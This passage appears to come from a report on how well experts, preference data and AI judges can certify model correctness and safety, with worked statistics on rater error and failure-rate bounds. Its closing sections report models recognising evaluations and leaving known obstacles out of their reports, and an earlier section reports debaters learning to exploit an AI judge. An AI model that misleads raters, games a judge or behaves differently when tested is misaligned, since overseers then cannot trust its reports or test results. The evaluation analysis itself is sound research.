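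This method misses errors that the model makes confidently. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and experts review only the 300 answers the model is unsure about. Those 300 include 70 of the wrong answers, and the experts catch 90% of them, or 63. Of the 37 errors that remain, the experts missed seven and never saw the other 30. Hiring better experts wouldn't help catch those 30, but giving experts a random sample of the confident answers would at least show how common such errors are.

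Disagreement between judges can also help identify harder cases. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with doctors on records from a public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases, including 161 that the researchers chose because the ward doctors' and the models' diagnoses differed most. Both the ward doctors and the models scored worse on these 161 cases than on the rest.

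The two most senior panels then reviewed the 20 cases in which the models and the first panels differed most. Bassett and colleagues see the results as evidence that the models' combined diagnoses outperformed the first panels. That may be true of those 20 cases, but they don't show who is right more often across all 300, because selecting for disagreement collects the experts' mistakes, as with *Humanity's Last Exam*. This selection method also misses every case in which the doctors and the models make the same mistake.

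### Experts who audit AI corrections

The largest improvement comes from a study that gave experts AI advice and a way to focus on disputed items. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD students to check AI-written research reports in their own specialties, which included control theory, environmental engineering, engineering management, education and public health. Few other studies in this literature cover engineering.

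Each participant had published at least one first-author paper in the area, had written the questions that the reports answered, and had picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. For each selected sentence, they decided whether published research supported it. The researchers had hidden 143 sentences with known answers among the 621. They had put an error in 120 of these, such as crediting a finding to the wrong paper or changing "one factor" to "the primary factor". The other 23 made narrow claims that their sources supported. Participants knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden checks.

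Working alone, the experts classified only 60.8% of the hidden sentences correctly. They then audited the labels in three rounds, each with a stronger AI agent. The agent searched the literature and gave its verdict and evidence, and the expert decided whether to change the existing label. The experts didn't know how good the agents were, and the researchers warned them that both sides made mistakes. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first round, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

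Only 23 of the 143 hidden sentences were true, so rejecting all 143 would have scored 84%, far above what the experts managed alone. The experts got 56 wrong, and at least 33 of those mistakes were false sentences they accepted. They therefore accepted between 28% and 47% of the false sentences, in their own fields and with time to search. By the last round, only 13 mistakes remained, so at most 11% of the false sentences were still accepted.

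That large fall doesn't prove that the experts became better at telling true sentences from false ones. An expert could have gone from 61% to 84% just by growing more suspicious. Suspicion can't explain the whole rise, since an expert must accept at least 10 of the 23 true sentences to score 90.9%. Separate results for true and false sentences would show how much of the rise came from suspicion, but Huang and colleagues don't report them.

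The first audit round offers better evidence of good judgment. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Expert alone | AI agent | Expert after audit | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The agent was right on 104 sentences (73%), and the audited labels were right on 115 (80%). An expert who always deferred to the agent would also have scored 73%, so the experts weren't simply deferring. They accepted the agent's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they were right and it was wrong.

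Repeated exposure could still account for some of the gain. The experts returned to the same reports up to three times, and a second look can reveal an error without help. Experts audited disagreements, so nothing prompted them to recheck a false sentence that both they and the agent had accepted. The fact that no expert corrected such a mistake therefore does not rule out an effect of repeated exposure. The study also had no group of experts who reviewed their work again without AI. The most useful control would tell experts only that another reviewer disagreed, without giving the reviewer's evidence. If their accuracy rose just as much, the benefit would come from knowing where to look.

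Auditing took the experts fairly little time once they had done the first round. The number of sentences that needed their attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247, then 182, and all three audit rounds took about a third of their total time. In a simulation where experts audited only three-quarters of the disagreements, final accuracy was 89.5%, almost as high as with a full audit.

The study also shows how narrow expertise can be. In a pilot, a researcher who specialised in training language models took longer and made more mistakes when checking a report on how such models retrieve documents. Second reviewers from slightly different specialties often deferred to the first, which could raise agreement without improving accuracy. Hard items may therefore need to be matched to raters by a narrower specialty than "engineer" or "computer scientist".

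### AI judges in place of experts

If AI systems can correct experts, developers may want to use them as judges. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared AI judges with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For 25 prompts in each field, the AI judges and the experts picked the better of two answers. The AI judges agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%.

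These figures are modest, since coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. If each side picked the first and second answers equally often, they would equal Cohen's kappas of 0.36 and 0.28. But perfect agreement isn't realistic when even physicians using explicit HealthBench criteria disagreed on more than a fifth of cases. The judges were also 2024 models.

Newer models come closer to experts in medicine. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine AI models mark short answers to exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. The best AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' majority verdict, while a typical physician reached 0.709 against the majority of the other nine. The physicians could see each question's official answer, so this test was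 easier than judging an answer from scratch.

Physicians could decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise, and the median rate of declining rose from 2.7% to 13.7% as questions got harder. Gemini 3 Flash never declined in 19,000 judgments, and neither did GPT-5.4 Mini. A developer who replaces experts with either model can't use abstentions to decide which answers to send to a human.

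Four of the five models that judged their own answers marked them correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did. Philipp and colleagues interpret this as bias, but the comparison doesn't adjust for how lenient each judge is towards all answers, so some of the gap may be general leniency. The rest could also arise without favouritism, because a model whose training led it to treat daily methotrexate dosing as correct will write that answer and mark it correct for the same reason.

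In the Johannesburg study, three AI models acted as a jury and scored diagnoses from 1 to 5. Their average scores for diagnostic accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the expert panels' scores, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel. The human figure comes from only 30 cases, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.65. On weighted kappa, the jury's lead was much smaller, 0.44 to 0.41, because the jury scored about one point lower than the panels on average. Bassett and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the jury's scores to match the panels'.

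The jury never saw the patients' records, so it could not have replaced the specialists. It judged how well each diagnosis matched the one the specialists had reached. This is a useful way to extend 300 expert diagnoses to thousands of model outputs, but an error in an expert diagnosis affects every score based on it. Having the specialists' diagnosis may also explain why the jury models, unlike those in the German study, showed no systematic preference for their own answers.

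We can't use an AI judge's agreement with people to estimate how often it is correct unless we know how often those people are correct. Suppose experts choose the right answer in 85% of pairs and an AI judge agrees with them on 90%. In the other 10%, either the experts or the AI is right. The AI's accuracy could therefore be as low as 75%, if the experts are right in all of those pairs, or as high as 95%, if the AI is. A judge that always agreed with the experts would also be right 85% of the time, and one that always agreed with lay raters would repeat their mistakes, such as choosing the daily dose of methotrexate when they did.

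Huang and colleagues tested their fact-checking agent on ExpertQA, an older dataset labeled by experts. The agent disagreed with the official label on 90 of 200 sentences. Experts then rechecked 30 of the disputed sentences without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the agent on 28. These experts could use AI tools, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as the agent. Even so, a developer who looked only at agreement with the official labels could easily have rejected a good fact-checker.

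### Persuasion and shared blind spots

An aid can change a rater's mind without improving their judgment. In the first *DeepFact* audit, the agent led experts to change only four correct labels, but nobody had trained it to persuade them. If developers reward a critic whenever raters accept its criticism, it has the same incentive to mislead as the models in Wen's experiment. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study that trained debaters using a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another study from the same year found that debate training led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on AI feedback, so an opponent may limit the problem without removing it.

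Aids also fail when they share the mistakes of the model or person they are supposed to check. After the first *DeepFact* audit, 28 labels were still wrong. Four were due to persuasion, and eight were due to the expert refusing a valid correction. In the other 16, the expert and the agent had made the same mistake, so there was no dispute to resolve. The stronger agents in later rounds removed some of these errors by finding evidence that both had missed.

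Using a model from another company as the critic should help, but probably less than adding an independent reviewer. In the Johannesburg study, the ten models tended to do well and badly on the same cases, and models from the same company were the most alike. If all ten had learned that patients take methotrexate daily, none of them would flag the error as critic or judge, and a model assigned to defend the weekly dose in a debate would be unlikely to produce a good argument.

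## What can preference data certify about safety?

Even if every rater could recognise the safer of two answers, their choices wouldn't show that either answer was safe, because a preference judgment only compares the two. To certify a model as safe, a developer has to show that it fails less often than some acceptable limit, and comparisons don't establish what that limit is.

### Scores without a zero point

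Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, no amount of preference data can show where zero lies. Anyone who uses the formula has to set zero by an arbitrary rule. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero, which would turn scores of 3, 2 and 1 into 1, 0 and −1. Zero is then the average score of whichever answers the raters compared. If the developer adds a batch of terrible answers, the scores of the original answers rise even though those answers haven't improved.

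*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) describes an equivalent version in which all scores are positive and only their ratios matter. Doubling every score leaves the ratios unchanged, so a score of 2 has no fixed meaning there either.

Better raters don't supply the missing zero. Imagine raters who always choose a safe answer over an unsafe one, and toss a coin when both are safe or both are unsafe. If the new model fails on a share f_new of prompts and the old one on a share f_old, the new model wins this share of comparisons:

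1/2 + (f_old − f_new)/2

| New model's failure rate | Old model's failure rate | New model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | 60% |

The developer could conclude from a 60% win rate that the new model fails 20 percentage points less often than the old one, and that the old model therefore fails at least 20% of the time, since no failure rate is below zero. But they couldn't tell where the new model's failure rate falls between 0% and 80%.

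A developer can set a zero point by adding something from outside the comparisons, such as a reference answer known to be harmless. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that Anthropic compared Claude 2's responses with a fixed refusal. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model produced a response that scored as more harmful than the refusal. A refusal is a sensible zero point for a request to build a bomb, but a worse one for the methotrexate question, because a patient who gets no answer may guess the dose.

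Developers can also let raters reject both answers, or ask them to score each answer on a rubric with fixed meanings for each score. Both methods add judgments about individual answers, which raters can also get wrong.

A safety case can compare an AI system with the way people already do the job. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) does this for evaluating contract bids. Across 200 synthetic cases, an AI working with a human gave inconsistent decisions 0.2 percentage points less often than two humans did, and the paper concludes that the new process is no worse than the old. If each case counts once, that difference is less than half a case, so the AI process could easily be a few points worse. Consistency is also evidence of reliability, not of whether the decisions are correct.

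### Do clinicians choose the safer answer?

Preferences can't show that an answer is safe, but they might still favour safer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The dataset contains 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries.

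Clinicians also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 means an answer has notable issues, such as the potential to mislead, and −2 means it is dangerous or materially misleading. Both count as failures in the study, so these ratings have a fixed reference point that the choices lack.

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety. Part of their evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons with complete data, in which the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both. The table compares the chosen answer's rating with the other answer's, and its last column excludes ties.

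| Criterion | Higher | Same | Lower | Higher, when ratings differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

In the study, the chosen answer was no more harmless than the other in 46.0% of comparisons, and nearly all of these were ties. When both answers are safe, a clinician can sensibly choose the clearer one. Ties between two unsafe answers are more worrying, because the preference label doesn't show that the chosen answer is unsafe. The study doesn't report how many ties were of each kind.

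When the ratings did differ, clinicians almost always chose the answer they had rated safer. But the 93% figure probably overstates how closely their choices follow safety, because the same clinician made both judgments. A clinician who liked an answer may have rated its safety generously, much as a bad first impression affected fact-checking in Hosking's experiment. Safety ratings from clinicians who hadn't made the choice would be a fairer test.

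The 4.0% still amounts to about 200 comparisons in which a clinician preferred the answer they rated lower for harmlessness. Choosing an answer rated +1 over one rated +2 because it is easier to follow may be reasonable, but choosing one rated −2 over one rated 0 is not. The study doesn't separate these cases.

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the choices from different features of the answers. They measured success with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than a coin toss and 1 for one that predicts every choice with certainty. The score was 0.551 with harmlessness and accuracy ratings, 0.588 with what the researchers call surface features (length, clarity and completeness), and 0.731 with all the features together.

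The gap between 0.551 and 0.588 is small. Random guessing would assign a 50% probability to each choice the clinicians made. Using the safety ratings raises the geometric average of these probabilities to 73%, using the surface features raises it to 75%, and using all the features raises it to 83%. The two groups of features also overlap heavily, since together they explain far less than the sum of what each explains alone.

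Completeness is only partly a surface feature. Clinicians rated it, and an answer about methotrexate that leaves out kidney function is both less complete and less safe. If completeness were excluded, the surface features might well have explained less than the safety ratings did.

Refusals and referrals to a professional explained almost none of the clinicians' choices between answers. The models rarely refused or referred, so this is only weak evidence that clinicians don't penalise caution.

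### Comparing the models' rankings

The paper's main contrast between models is also weaker than it looks. GPT-OSS-120B, the model clinicians liked most, had a harmlessness failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers describe as more conservative. But Gemini came second in preference, and the two models' Bradley–Terry scores, 0.82 and 0.73, imply that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Gemini only 52% of the time. DeepSeek-Chat, which came third, had the lowest failure rate, at 5.0%. Llama 3.3 is a better example for the researchers' argument, since it failed in 6.8% of ratings and came eleventh out of twelve.

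A figure in the paper gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the scores and failure rates that the paper lists for the twelve models give −0.06, or practically no relationship. With only twelve models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. If the −0.61 used preference scores, it would mean that preferred models failed less often, which contradicts the paper's argument. It would support the argument only if it used rank numbers, with 1 for the favourite.

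Other statements in the paper don't match its results either. It says that some of the most preferred models had negative average ratings for harmlessness and accuracy, but in its results no model has a negative average for harmlessness, and the only one with a negative average for accuracy ranked ninth. In an analysis by case length, the harmlessness failure rate is 22% for short cases and 37% for long ones. None of the twelve models has an overall rate above 18.0%, so these rates and the overall rates must be based on different data or definitions.

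Even a correct correlation would be hard to interpret, because the models faced different cases. Five of the twelve models also had to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians found a failure of accuracy or harmlessness in 89.9% of the ECG responses. They compare models on the same case, so a model can win most of its ECG comparisons while getting most ECGs wrong. Its preference score and failure rate could therefore both be high even if every clinician always chose the safer answer. Elhassan and colleagues accept that their data can't show which model is intrinsically safest.

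The proposed remedy is to reverse a clinician's choice whenever the same clinician rated the rejected answer as more harmless or more accurate, then refit the Bradley–Terry scores. This would reverse at most about 6% of the choices in the 5,168 comparisons. It may well produce a better ranking, but the new scores, like the original ones, have no zero point.

The study supports the narrower claim that a model can win comparisons and still be unsafe. Clinicians gave their favourite model failing harmlessness ratings nearly a fifth of the time, which could not have been inferred from its preference score. MOOVE covers only medicine, so it is an open question whether engineers' choices would follow their own safety ratings as closely.

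### How many clean outputs are enough?

To put a limit on how often a model fails, raters have to judge each output as acceptable or not. Suppose they check n outputs, drawn independently, and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 3,000 clean outputs, the bound is 0.1%. A chatbot with that failure rate would give about 1,000 unsafe answers to a million questions about medicines.

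The rule assumes that raters notice every failure. If they catch only a share s, failures show up at a rate of ps, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(ns)

| Share of failures caught | Bound from 3,000 clean outputs | Clean outputs needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 60% | 0.17% | 5,000 |
| 35% | 0.29% | 8,600 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 30,000 |

The lower rows are realistic. Kabir's programmers caught about 60% of wrong answers. Shekar's lay readers rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy medical answers, although some of those answers were probably fine. Raters in Wen's reading experiment caught 59% of the model's errors before its training and 35% afterwards. A developer who measured s before training and used it afterwards would report a bound of 0.17% when the right figure was 0.29%.

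Missed failures also let unsafe models pass tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If raters caught every failure, a model that fails on 1% of prompts would have a 0.5% chance of completing a test of that size with no recorded failures. If raters caught only one failure in ten, the chance would rise to 59%.

Developers can estimate s by mixing in outputs with known errors. If raters catch 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 45%, which would raise the bound to 0.22%. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's real ones. If raters catch every clumsy mistake but no polished ones, and nine-tenths of the planted errors are clumsy, the estimate of s would be 90%, but no number of clean outputs would limit how common polished mistakes could be.

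Adding raters raises s only if they miss different failures. If five raters each independently catch 60% of failures, and one rater's flag is enough for a failure to count as caught, together they catch 99%.

The formula also treats the outputs as independent, and they often aren't. The 3,000 outputs might be ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and a model that fails once on a prompt is likely to fail on it again. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides n by

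1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of outputs per group and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 outputs count as about 1,580, and the bound with perfect raters rises from 0.10% to 0.19%. (Kaur describes this as a rough approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.)

The Claude 2 test shows why developers should report whether they count harmful responses or the prompts that produced them. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts but counted the prompts with at least one harmful response. The data suggest that between 0.3% and 3.1% of such prompts would produce at least one harmful response in five attempts. But users receive individual responses, and readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response from the published numbers.

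An upper bound on the failure rate applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the users' queries. The users' queries were mostly ordinary, so the test sets might still resemble real attacks. Preference datasets may be closer to ordinary use, but they can contain few prompts on any one specialist topic. If 30 of 3,000 prompts concern drug doses and raters find no failures among them, the upper bound on the failure rate for drug doses is about 10%.

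MOOVE has the same problem. Elhassan and colleagues list general surgery among the lowest-risk specialties because none of the 41 responses in that specialty failed on accuracy or harmlessness. Even if the raters were perfect, the true failure rate could still be 7%.

### When raters flag safe outputs

Raters also reject some safe outputs, especially if they are unsure and cautious. If they flag a share f of safe outputs by mistake, the overall rate of flags is

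q = ps + (1 − p)f

and solving for the true failure rate gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose raters flag 90 of 3,000 outputs, or 3%. If they catch 60% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of safe outputs, the estimated failure rate is 1.7%. If they wrongly flag 1% of safe outputs instead, the estimate rises to 3.4%, and at 3% it falls to zero.

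The correction is nearly useless for rare failures. The same raters would raise an average of 60 flags for a model with no failures and 62 for one that fails on 0.1% of prompts, but chance alone typically moves the count by about eight.

It is better to send the flagged outputs to experts. If the experts find that all 60 are safe, the developer has no confirmed failures and can again use 3/(ns), where s is now the share of failures that raters flag and experts then confirm. If raters flag 60% of failures and experts confirm 90% of those, s is 54% and the bound is 0.19%. The experts read 60 outputs instead of 3,000, but they never see the failures that the raters missed.

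### Showing that one model is safer than another

Developers often make the more modest claim that a new model is safer than the last one. Supporting that claim can take more data than showing that a single model's failure rate is below a given limit. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

That figure assumes that raters judge each output safe or unsafe. If they instead had to pick one answer from each pair, the test would need about 250,000 comparisons, even if they always chose a safe answer over an unsafe one. In 98.5% of pairs, both answers would be safe or both unsafe, so raters would choose at random, and the new model would win only 50.25% of all comparisons. If raters could record a tie on safety, about 3,600 pairs would be enough.

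Real raters don't choose at random when both answers are safe, and even a slight advantage in style could easily outweigh a safety effect of a quarter of a percentage point. A developer who wants to learn about safety from comparisons therefore has to ask raters about safety separately and allow ties.

Preference comparisons between models are more useful when the raters' error rates are known. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair is correct, and raters prefer model A's answer to model B's in 55% of pairs. If raters are right 80% of the time, A is correct in (0.55 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 58%, of pairs. If a misleading cue lowers their accuracy to 35%, A is correct in only 33% of pairs. The same preferences would therefore favour different models depending on the raters' accuracy. The calculation also assumes that raters are equally good at spotting both models' errors, which may be false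 if only one of the models learned from those raters' preferences.

The table sets out which claims preference judgments can support.

| Claim | Do preference judgments support it? | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| People like these raters prefer A's answers to B's | Yes | Prompts and raters that represent the intended use |
| A's answers seem clearer or kinder than B's | Yes, if raters judge that quality separately | Prompts and raters that represent the intended use |
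| A is correct more often than B on specialist questions | Only with known rater error rates | Verified pairs from the same field and the same models |
| A gives unsafe answers less often than B | Only with known rater error rates | A separate question about safety that allows ties |
| A fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts | No | A verdict on each of thousands of outputs, and a known detection rate |
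| A is safe enough to advise patients | No | An agreed limit, and evidence on how severe the failures are and what safeguards catch |
| A behaves the same way when nobody is testing it | No | Monitoring in real use, and tests of whether A recognises evaluations |

### What developers' safety documents rely on

The safety documents that developers published in 2026 mostly rely on evidence other than preference data. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on a set of evaluations. These evaluations test whether the model did the right thing on a given input. One example is a question about the right dose of a drug, a harmless request with a high risk of unintended harm.

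A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes three safety findings that do not measure which answers people preferred. The model's rate of harmless responses was slightly lower than its predecessor's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. When it worked as an agent without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic also judged that the model could help with known chemical or biological weapons but not with new ones.

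OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on HealthBench, invented facts, attempts to get around the models' safety training, and following restrictions. Another section covers performance in cases that users flagged. Flags are a good way to use ordinary people's judgments because each one concerns a particular failure. But a patient who believes an answer that wrongly says to take methotrexate daily has no reason to flag it, so the cases will underrepresent errors that users can't recognise.

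Experts sometimes provide an absolute measure. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's account of a biological weapons test in which teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders scored the teams' plans for feasibility, and none has so far scored above 3 out of 10. The graders also estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have counted as too dangerous. The complaint is fair, because even when a scale has a zero point, someone has to decide which score is unacceptable, preferably before seeing the results.

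Google does appear to set such limits. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, another of Mowshowitz's reviews, the company reports that its red teaming results, from tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, "satisfied required launch thresholds". He also accuses Google of switching its baseline between two older models so that the new one always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy. If he is right, those comparisons show little about safety.

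Honest comparisons with a predecessor can also miss a gradual decline. If a developer accepts a drop of 0.2 percentage points at each release because it is within the margin of error, the total drop could reach two points after ten releases. Outsiders could track this if developers published the numbers of failures and trials. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both numbers exactly.

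Some developers want to combine their evidence in a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, which other safety-critical industries also use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) diagrams the structure, from a top-level goal through smaller goals to the evidence for each. In a safety case for a medical chatbot, preference judgments could support the smaller goal that patients find its answers clear, but not the goal that its doses are correct.

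OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include checking training data by hand, keeping records that an AI agent can't alter, and live monitoring that can pause training. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's public release.

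OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before its public release. During research, OpenAI depends heavily on isolating and monitoring the model because it can't yet rely on the model to behave well. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment.

Trying to cause failures can provide much stronger evidence than passively checking outputs. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single campaign that finds nothing divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Getting the same evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean outputs if an unsafe model failed on 0.1% of them and a safe one on 0.05%. But a campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe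 models provides no evidence. Developers can measure the 90% success rate only by trying the campaign on models they know to be unsafe, just as they need planted errors to learn what raters miss.

Red teaming is also less reliable if models can tell they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI also found that the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A rater would probably prefer a report that omitted the obstacles to one that mentioned them. The rater would need a record of what the model had done to discover the omission.
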